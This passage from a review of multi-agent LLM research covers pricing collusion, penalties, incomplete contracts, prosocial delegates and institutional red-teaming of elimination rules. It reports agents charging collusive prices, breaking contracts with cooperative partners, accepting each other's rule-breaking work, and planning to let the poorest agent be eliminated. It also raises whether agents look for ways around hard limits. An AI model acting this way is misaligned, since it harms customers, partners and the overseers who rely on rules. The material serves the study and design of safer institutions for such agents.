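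Asking the model isn't a reliable check either. GPT-4 told the researchers that it wouldn't help a user collude with other sellers, but a shopkeeper who got the same answer could still end up charging collusive prices. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and the average price was 1.79.

The effect also appeared outside shops, in a repeated two-bidder auction where the winner paid its own bid. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below what the item was worth to them, and each earned about 11.5% of that value per round. Those told that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%.

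### Penalties that sellers didn't know about

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compares a warning with a penalty, using the same market and prompts. The sellers were agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. In the warning condition, the prompt said that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties, but there were none. In the penalty condition, a program deducted money from sellers that charged more than the competitive price, and deducted more the longer they did so. The prompt didn't mention the deductions, so the sellers saw only that they earned less.

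This design separates payoffs from information, which the Cournot study didn't do. The table shows average prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 maximises the sellers' joint profit:

| Condition | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

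With the profit prompt, the hidden penalty brought prices close to the competitive level. Garra searched the sellers' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. So a penalty can work without an accompanying instruction.

Cahyono's unexplained penalty had much less effect on agents that broke the rules by accepting each other's work. Garra's sellers could probably learn from their penalty more easily, because they had 300 rounds in which to try many prices and compare the profits, while Cahyono's agents could only accept or reject.

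The extra seller drew a random price close to the original competitive level each round. It lowered prices the most, even though Garra recalculated the scale to account for the added competition. But a regulator using this method would have to put a real competitor into the market, while a penalty leaves the number of sellers unchanged.

Each figure in the table comes from only seven runs, so the difference between the warning and the penalty may be partly due to chance. The difference between the two prompts is larger. Switching from the profit prompt to the undercutting prompt lowered the score by 0.74, while the penalty lowered it by 0.49, so the most effective change within the original two-seller market was an instruction.

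But the sellers choose their own instructions. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, two firms that both used the profit prompt earned more in total than two that both used the undercutting prompt. When the firms used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. Competition may therefore push some sellers towards the undercutting prompt, which is better for customers, but sellers that already enjoy high prices have little reason to switch together. A regulator can't rely on sellers to write the right prompt and would have trouble specifying it in advance. It can penalize high prices whatever prompts the sellers use, as long as it knows roughly what the competitive price would be.

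## What rules cannot cover and prosocial delegates can

Fines for high prices or overdrafts depend on things that a regulator or platform can often measure. Much else that matters to principals is harder to observe or prove, such as how urgently a firm needs extra capacity or how carefully its delegate checked a report. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a good result. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty of observing or proving such things limits what any rule can achieve with self-interested delegates, and that prosocial delegates, which value everyone's welfare as well as their own payoff, can do better.

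The argument builds on the theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't cover every situation that matters. The parties may fail to foresee a situation, find it too expensive to write into the contract, or know that they couldn't prove to a court that it had occurred.

### The steps of the argument

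Suppose the pool's owner can measure how much capacity each delegate takes but can't tell urgent jobs from ordinary ones. An ordinary overdraft earns firm A 1 and costs firm B 2, while an overdraft for an urgent job earns A 3. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A rule can depend only on what its maker can observe and verify. Situations that the maker can't tell apart form a cell, and the rule has to be the same throughout the cell. Urgent and ordinary jobs are in one cell.
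2. Some cells contain situations that call for different actions. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its situations. The pool's cell is incontractible, because the firms together do best if A overdraws for an urgent job but not for an ordinary one.
3. Under every available rule, there is some chance of a situation in which no best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Huang and colleagues call this strict incontractibility.
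4. Self-interested delegates therefore leave a loss that no available rule removes. The cooperation gap is the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the total in the best equilibrium under the rule. The theorem states that this gap is always above zero.

According to the paper, the gap is at least the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome short of the best.

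### How much the theorem assumes

The conclusion follows almost directly from the third step. If no best outcome is an equilibrium in some situation, the best equilibrium there is worse than the best outcome, so the average loss is above zero. It is more useful to ask when the third step is true.

Rules can sometimes produce the best outcome even when it depends on something a contract can't specify. If a contract requires either firm to pay the other 2 for each overdraft, A's delegate will overdraw for an urgent job, which gains 3, but not for an ordinary one, which gains 1. Both choices are best for the two firms together, even though the payment is the same whether or not the job is urgent. This works because A's delegate knows how urgent its job is and the payment makes A bear the cost to B.

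Huang and colleagues prove that strict incontractibility holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, nobody can prove that a delegate has defected, so any payment is the same whether it defects or not and can't affect its choice. In the other, defection is provable but the possible payments are too small to deter it. The pool's contract would fail this way if the firms could enforce a payment of only 0.5, since an ordinary overdraft gains 1. Both cases follow from the deterrence condition for fines, since the chance of detection is zero in the first and the sanction is too low in the second. The researchers accept that their result doesn't apply if a contract can cover everything relevant, but they consider such settings unrealistic.

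An older objection to the whole approach comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties who can't describe future situations may still be able to estimate future payoffs and write their contract in terms of those. The argument assumes they can commit never to renegotiate, which other economists have disputed.

### How prosocial a delegate has to be

A delegate with a prosocial weight of λ maximises

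its own payoff + λ × the total payoff of all players.

In the original two-firm game, if B's delegate cooperates, A's delegate values cooperating at 2 + 4λ and defecting at 3 + 3λ. If B's delegate defects, the values are 3λ and 1 + 2λ. In both cases, the two choices are equally good at λ = 1, and cooperating is better when λ is higher. At λ = 1, the delegate gives B's profit half as much weight as A's, because A's profit counts both on its own and in the total, while B's counts only in the total.

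Prosocial delegates can close the gap only if they know what the rule maker doesn't. If A's delegate couldn't tell whether its own job was urgent, caring about B wouldn't help it decide when to overdraw. Huang and colleagues' result therefore requires delegates to have enough information to identify the best outcome. They also prove that giving every delegate the same prosocial weight preserves any equilibrium that was already best for the group. Deviating from such an equilibrium can't raise a delegate's own payoff or the group's total, so a prosocial delegate has no reason to deviate.

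### When a contract can't mention effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues added hidden effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses whether to cooperate and whether to work hard, but a contract can depend only on the first choice. In one scenario, two AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Outsiders can see how much abuse occurs but not how much work went into the safeguards.

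Applying the researchers' formula to the two-firm game, and multiplying by 12 to avoid fractions, gives these payoffs when both delegates cooperate:

| | B's delegate works hard | B's delegate coasts |
|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate works hard** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **A's delegate coasts** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

Without a contract, both selfish delegates defect and each firm gets 10. A contract can prevent defection, but each delegate then prefers to coast while the other works. In the best equilibrium, one works hard and the other coasts, for a total of 43, compared with 44 if both worked hard. Coasting gains a delegate's own firm 2 and lowers the total by only 1, so λ must be at least 2 to prevent it. A delegate just prosocial enough to give up defection may therefore still coast.

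The scenarios came from a benchmark that Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, built by turning entries in a database of AI risks into simple games. Five models played 27,000 one-round games, including versions without hidden effort. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some had neither. In two of the three contract conditions, the players first negotiated an agreement. It was either unenforced or turned into code that could fine a player, move payoffs between players or override a choice to defect. The table shows efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, meaning the share of games that reached the best possible outcome:

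| | Selfish instruction | Neither instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

The 39% in the last row understates how well enforced contracts worked. A game counts as efficient only if both players cooperate and work hard, so two selfish delegates in the best equilibrium of the example would score zero despite losing only 1 of 44. In every prisoner's dilemma built with this formula, a contract that prevents defection can remove all but a twenty-fourth of the loss that selfish play causes without one. The theorem guarantees that some loss remains, but here it can be very small.

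The actual loss was much larger. Selfish players with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial players earned without contracts. The selfish players cooperated only 82% of the time, so some contracts didn't prevent defection. Poor contracts and poor coordination therefore probably caused most of the shortfall, and better rules might fix them.

The middle column also weakens the case against contracts. Agents given neither instruction rarely reached the best outcome without a contract, but did so in nearly nine games out of ten with one, whether or not it was enforced. A sample prompt for the unenforced contract told players to "honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", which is a cooperative instruction. The agreement couldn't mention effort, yet most of these agents worked hard anyway. A principal that doesn't tell its delegate to be selfish may therefore need much less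 extra prosociality than the first column suggests.

#### Substitutes and complements

Without hidden effort, a contract could cover everything that mattered, and prosocial instructions added only 16 percentage points to the efficiency of selfish agents with enforced contracts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With hidden effort, they added about 60 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in a stag hunt. Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosociality are substitutes when the contract can cover everything relevant, and complements when it can't.

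A prosocial instruction therefore adds little to a rule such as a cap on computing capacity, which the pool's software can measure exactly. It would add more if the two firms' delegates were writing software together and neither firm could check how thoroughly the other's delegate had tested its part.

### Why enforced contracts didn't help the fishery

The second experiment used a fishery based on GovSim. Five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they left at the end of a month doubled, up to that limit, and fishing ended for good if the stock fell too low. If each agent took 10 tons a month from a full lake, the group could catch 600 tons over the 12 months. In half the runs, the growth rate was uncertain. Each group had zero to five prosocial agents, and the agents could vote on a contract every month.

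Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons compared with no contract when the growth rate was fixed, and made no significant difference when the rate was uncertain.

Enforced contracts kept more fish in the lake, and fishing lasted an average of 8.3 months with them, compared with 6.2 months for selfish groups without a contract. But the agents often set limits far below what the lake could sustain. One group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member 1.5 tons a month until the stock had recovered to 75 tons. Such limits probably did less damage when they weren't enforced, because agents could ignore them.

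Groups also failed to update their contracts. A group of Grok agents with 70 tons in the lake agreed to catch 6 tons each in the next round and planned to raise this to 10 later. But the code fixed each agent's catch at 6 tons a month until the group replaced the contract. If they never did, they would still catch only 30 tons a month in total when the lake could sustain 50. Across all groups, agents renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their enforced contract was inefficient. This doesn't answer Maskin and Tirole, because failing to renegotiate isn't the same as committing not to.

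Because the growth rate was fixed, the agents could have written the ideal rule. The loss came from poor drafting, so it was not a cooperation gap in the theorem's sense. A competent platform could have imposed the 10-ton limit itself, so the fishery results support prosocial delegates mainly where delegates have to write their own rules.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, found similar weaknesses in business contracts. Their agents negotiated a catering contract and carried it out over several weeks, with uncertain prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The agents didn't add clauses for such events unless the prompt asked for them. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on a contract that benefited both sides. A contract can be incomplete because nobody thought to include a clause that would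 have been easy to write and verify.

Nothing forced these agents to keep their contracts, and they broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes. Telling the agents not to do this, or describing institutional incentives against it, lowered the range to 2.8 to 13.1% but also reduced their earnings.

### What the prosocial prompt assumed

In the fishery, the prosocial prompt told each agent that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, it would "get 50 as reward". This replaced the agent's own goal with the group's, which corresponds to an infinitely large λ, so the experiment can't show how well a moderately prosocial delegate would do. The near-perfect scores in the two-player games show mainly that these models follow such an instruction when they can see the payoffs and the other player has the same instruction.

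Models don't always follow instructions to be prosocial. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks in which the helper loses nothing by helping. Some models still disregarded the group's results even when explicitly told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Tiny incentives made a difference for models that understood the task but wouldn't help, so a small change to the payoffs worked where an instruction had failed. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that models often didn't act on an explicit moral context, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff.

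The benefits also depend on whether the other agents are prosocial. Huang and colleagues report that a single selfish agent can make the fishery collapse and can earn more than the others while it lasts. Suppose four agents each take 10 tons from a full lake and the fifth takes 50. The remaining 10 tons grow to 20 by the next month, when the whole group can sustainably catch only 10.

The researchers suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and admit only those with a prosocial goal. Someone outside the delegates would have to guarantee that the goal stays in place, as with any instruction that one principal shows another. Prosocial delegates from separate principals would therefore still depend on a rule.

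### Training delegates to be prosocial

Developers can instead try to build prosociality into the model through training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained an existing small language model further on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They based the rewards on moral theories rather than only on the model's own points. A deontological reward depended on the model's actions, and a utilitarian one depended on the consequences for both players. This training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the new strategies carried over to other simple games.

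*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the model had learned a general moral outlook. A delegate that has learned to cooperate in payoff tables may not recognise the same dilemma in a negotiation over delivery dates.

*Pedagogical Games* tested transfer to less similar tasks. Training on games that contained only numbers and no moral language reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This worked only with repeated public goods games, where a whole group depends on a common fund, and not with two-player games. The difficulty of the games also had to match the model's ability. The result makes the training approach more promising, but a developer couldn't assume that any cooperative game would work.

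Another method sets the strength of the moral motive explicitly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used an economic formula to generate examples of how a selfish player and a morally motivated player would act, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. The moral player gives a weight κ to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, and 1 − κ to its own payoff. In the two-firm game, a firm gains 1 by defecting, but it gets 1 less when both firms defect than when both cooperate. The moral player therefore cooperates when κ exceeds 1/2.

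Training can also make a delegate cooperate selectively, as it did in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. But if its partner's effort is hidden, the delegate may know no more about it than the contract's enforcer does.

Training is harder for a principal to undo than a prompt, but also harder for other principals to check. Nobody can read a prosocial weight directly from a model's parameters the way they can read a sentence in a prompt, so other principals would have to rely on tests, the developer's word or an independent certificate.

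### The case for designing institutions

Huang also helped write a paper that emphasizes rules instead. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, shares at least three authors with *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. It argues that individually aligned agents can still cause collective harm when they share codebases, databases or computing power, and that researchers should therefore evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it works under.

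The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because one argues that prosocial delegates are needed even under good rules and the other that good rules are needed even when delegates behave well. The position paper describes current alignment techniques as aimed at responding appropriately to humans. A delegate can do that for its own user while ignoring everyone else, which a prosocial delegate would not do.

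Prosocial delegates need rules partly because they still have to coordinate. The all-collective groups in Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game contributed too much. This problem did not arise in the two-player experiments, where the best outcome required the same obvious choice from both players. Huang and colleagues themselves cite a 2010 result that altruism can make outcomes worse in some congestion games, where the best route depends on which routes others take. A rule that assigns drivers to routes could help them more than caring more about each other would.

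The position paper calls for research on what makes a sanction understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and on how a group recovers after cooperation breaks down. It does not call for more punishment. It proposes testing institutions across different models, resources and groups. A poster for the paper adds that people should have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as they bear the consequences. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly calls for both capable, aligned agents and institutions that remain under legitimate human authority.

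Rules can also achieve a good deal with delegates that aren't prosocial. Ng and Shen told every trader in their simulated market that it had no loyalty to others and no obligation to cooperate, yet the market with a mediator survived deliberate sabotage. This is consistent with the theorem, because a market can survive without reaching the best possible result. A platform that mainly needs to prevent collapse may be able to accept that shortfall, especially if it can't verify which delegates are prosocial.

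## Why the same rule works differently with different models

Researchers tested many of the rules described so far on only a few models, and even those few models sometimes reacted differently to the same guard or contract. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) studied this directly by giving seven models the same task under five rules. Red-teaming normally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In institutional red-teaming, the tester changes one rule, keeps the agents and the task the same, and looks for harm.

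### Five rules for who bears a loss

In Chen's game, three agents each hold some resources and have three rounds to contribute a set total to a common fund. After a failed first or second round, a rule determines which agent, if any, drops out, and that agent's remaining resources are lost. If the fund is still short after the third round, the game eliminates all remaining agents. The prompt tells agents to survive and become the richest. Elimination stands in for penalties such as shutting an agent down or limiting its computing power.

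Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. They have enough for all three to survive, but each rule gives them a different reason to hold back:

- **All or nothing:** Nobody drops out before the end. No agent can reach 10 alone, so paying is pointless for an agent that expects the others to pay nothing.
- **Random:** One agent drops out by lot after each failed round. Paying part of the total doesn't improve an agent's odds, so it may keep its resources and gamble. If nobody pays in the first round, there is a two-in-three chance that the agent with 5 or 6 drops out, and the other two then can't reach 10.
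- **Vote:** The agents vote one member out. They may hoard resources to bargain with and look for allies instead of filling the fund.
- **Poorest:** The agents with 5 and 6 can pay nothing, let the agent with 1 drop out, and then pay 10 of their remaining 11. They would keep 1 unit more between them if the poorest paid its unit and survived. But an agent that pays a lot in a round that fails may become the poorest itself.
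- **Richest:** The agent with 6 can pay 2, which makes the agent with 5 the richest. If nobody else pays, the agent with 5 drops out. The fund and the two survivors then have only 7 units in total, so the whole group is lost.

Chen tried all 19 ways of dividing 12 units among three agents in whole numbers, with every target from 1 to 12. This gave 228 situations, in which the models played 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated:

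| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

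The gap between the best and worst rule ranged from 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano to 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Eliminating the richest was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models. Voting was nearly harmless with GPT-4.1 Nano but was the worst rule for GPT-5.1. In the games that failed, GPT-5.1's agents paid only 5% of the target in the first round.

Chen concludes that no rule is a safe default. The all-or-nothing rule comes close, since five of the seven models never lost an agent under it. But the two that did, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were probably the most capable. A principal who tested the rule only on the smaller models would have had no warning of these losses.

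Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations. But four models lost fewer agents under this rule than when the richest agent was eliminated. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the survivors could still fill the fund in 96% of failed games after losing the poorest agent, but in only 33% after losing the richest. The rule can therefore suit the group while being very bad for the principal whose delegate has the least.

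This rule eliminated a poorest agent in 30 to 87% of games, depending on the model. The rule removes the poorest whenever a round fails, so these eliminations don't prove that the other agents targeted it. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of targeting. One agent planned to pay nothing so that agent A "remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated". It then planned to pay 12 units by itself, although no agent in that game had more than 10.

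#### The cooperative yardstick

Chen also compared the models with simulated agents that play the most cooperative equilibrium but pay a random amount 10% of the time. Every model did worse than these agents when the poorest dropped out and better when elimination was random.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two rules. The simulated agents lost 4% of their members under the first rule but 79% under the second, where their random mistakes did far more damage. GPT-4.1 Nano lost 15% and 9%, so it did 11 percentage points worse than the simulation under the first rule and 70 points better under the second. The raw shares in the table are a better guide to which rule is safer.

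The percentages come from a very simple game with three agents that couldn't communicate, and from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often real delegates would fail. The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same situations and prompts.

### Naming the agent that will lose

Chen then tested whether agents reacted to the rule itself or to the sentence describing it. GPT-5.1 played single-round games in 17 of the situations. In both versions, the poorest agent dropped out after a failure, but only one version of the prompt told the agents this. Naming the poorest agent raised the share of games in which it dropped out from 22% to 81%. Agents paid an average of 29% of the target when the prompt named it, compared with 129% when it didn't.

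Chen attributes this to the prominence of a named target, since the payoffs were identical. But the agents knew different things about those payoffs. An agent with 6 units knows it is safe if it is told that the poorest will drop out. If it isn't told who will drop out, it could be the one, so even a selfish agent has a reason to pay.

Another of Chen's tests suggests that the information in the sentence mattered more than its tone. When the sentence still named the poorest but left out the dramatic language, the poorest dropped out in 84% of three-round games instead of 87%.

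Hiding the target worked less well when the game lasted three rounds, and the poorest then dropped out in 65% of games. After the first elimination, agents worked out the hidden rule in about two-thirds of their written explanations. Their working it out can't be the whole reason, because most of the damage happened in the first round, before they had seen anyone drop out. Chen suggests that agents also seem to have less to lose by waiting when more rounds remain.

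Secrecy also had a drawback. When the rule removed the richest agent, hiding this raised the share of agents eliminated by 29 percentage points, because the richest agent no longer knew that it needed to act. Changing the instructions was about as effective as hiding the target. When the goal was cooperative instead of competitive, the poorest agent dropped out in 68% of three-round games, even though the prompt named it as the target.

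### When the description does the work

Chen's game has a rule about who drops out and a sentence describing that rule. The sentence is information, like the announcement of a fine. But a language model usually learns about a rule by reading a description of it, so a principal can change the model's behaviour as much by changing the description as by changing the rule.

Describing a payoff that doesn't exist may not work for long. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), the effect of promising a bonus that nobody pays depends on the model's sensitivity to text and may disappear when its context is reset. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, the payoffs are real, but their effect depends on what the agents know about them.

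Rewording a rule's description can change a model's behaviour even when it adds no new facts. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small models and found that reversing the order of two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such large effects were unusual. Changing only the presentation shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by adding a moral framing or reducing memory, did so in 56 of 111. A clearer description can also help. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), adding a "payoff tree" to an auction's description cut the average bidding error from 3.20 to 1.29 across four model families.

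The wording of a rule affects some models more than others. In the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied, whether it was told that the law required certified suppliers or only that an environmental regulation covered the purchase. GLM 4.7 Flash complied 83% of the time with the first wording and 19% with the second. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of how they trained the models predicted which ones would comply, so a principal has to test the model it plans to use.

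### Testing a rule before use

Chen's proposed procedure has six main steps:

1. Describe the situation, including how unequal the agents' resources are and whether one agent could reach the target alone.
2. List the possible rules, and note whether each one concentrates losses on a single agent, names that agent, or favours richer or poorer ones.
3. Decide in advance how often the group may fail and how often it may sacrifice a member it could have saved.
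4. Run the models under each rule, keeping everything else the same.
5. Reject the rules that exceed the limits, and certify the others only for this situation and these models.
6. After launch, check whether losses keep falling on the same kind of agent, and repeat the test if the resources, models, prompts or rules change.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The owner of the two firms' computing pool could follow these steps by running both firms' models on the same jobs, first with a charge for overdrafts and then with a cap.

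Certification needs many more trials than Chen's comparison did. Chen ran four to six games per rule in each situation, which is enough to compare averages across 228 situations. But six games without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is no higher than about 39%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 games without a failure.

Testers should also try several wordings of each rule. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that repeating a test with one wording can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of that wording. The paper measures the remaining uncertainty as the standard deviation of the effect across wordings, divided by the square root of the number of wordings. If the standard deviation is 10 points, testing 25 wordings reduces the uncertainty to 2 points.

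#### Cooperation that the rule didn't cause

A group may do well under a rule that did not cause its success. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents pay into a fund over ten rounds, with a known risk of losing their savings if the group missed its target. Four of the five models paid about as much when the risk was zero, although paying then helped nobody. A platform that saw such agents cooperate under a penalty might wrongly credit the penalty. It can check by running the same agents without the penalty.

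Success with copies of one model is also weak evidence of success in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round and the others had paid exactly their share. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 paid more than necessary, so they could cover the shortfall. Chen compared models separately, so a platform that admits many models would need to add mixed groups to the procedure.

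If the other delegates belong to different firms, a principal can't assemble the whole system alone. Reid and colleagues suggest that firms sharing an environment agree to test their agents together in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. Otherwise, a firm can build its own versions of the agents it expects to meet, but the results depend on how accurate its guesses are. Reid and colleagues also recommend starting with few agents and actions, then introducing faults such as delayed or contradictory messages.

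### After a model update

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one in the same game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Model size may explain part of the drop between the OpenAI models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

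The models also behaved differently at the end of a game. In the last round of ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. A platform that relies on repeated dealings should therefore check how a new model behaves when it has information that a relationship is ending.

Principals may not know that a model has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested four models for bias in startup investment decisions and returned to them a year later. Three were no longer available in the same way. The fourth had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini recommends recording the model version behind every response and repeating audits when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. A principal could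 also regularly rerun a small set of standard games to detect unannounced changes.

Fine-tuning a model can also require a new test. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that altered variants of a model cooperated differently from the original under the same incentives.

A retest should include the rules that the principal rejected earlier. Suppose a principal using Gemini 3 Pro had chosen to eliminate the richest agent, a rule under which only 9% of agents were lost in Chen's games. After a switch to Claude Haiku 4.5, losses under the same rule would be 58%. A principal who retested only that rule would discover the higher losses, but not that the all-or-nothing rule, under which 41% of agents were lost with Gemini, led to no losses with Haiku.

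Hard limits need less retesting because they hold whichever model the principal uses. The principal still has to check how the new model behaves when it reaches a limit, including whether it looks for a way around it. Fines, votes, reputation systems and contracts depend entirely on how delegates react, so they need the full test. That test should include groups that mix the old and new versions, since separate principals are unlikely to upgrade on the same day.
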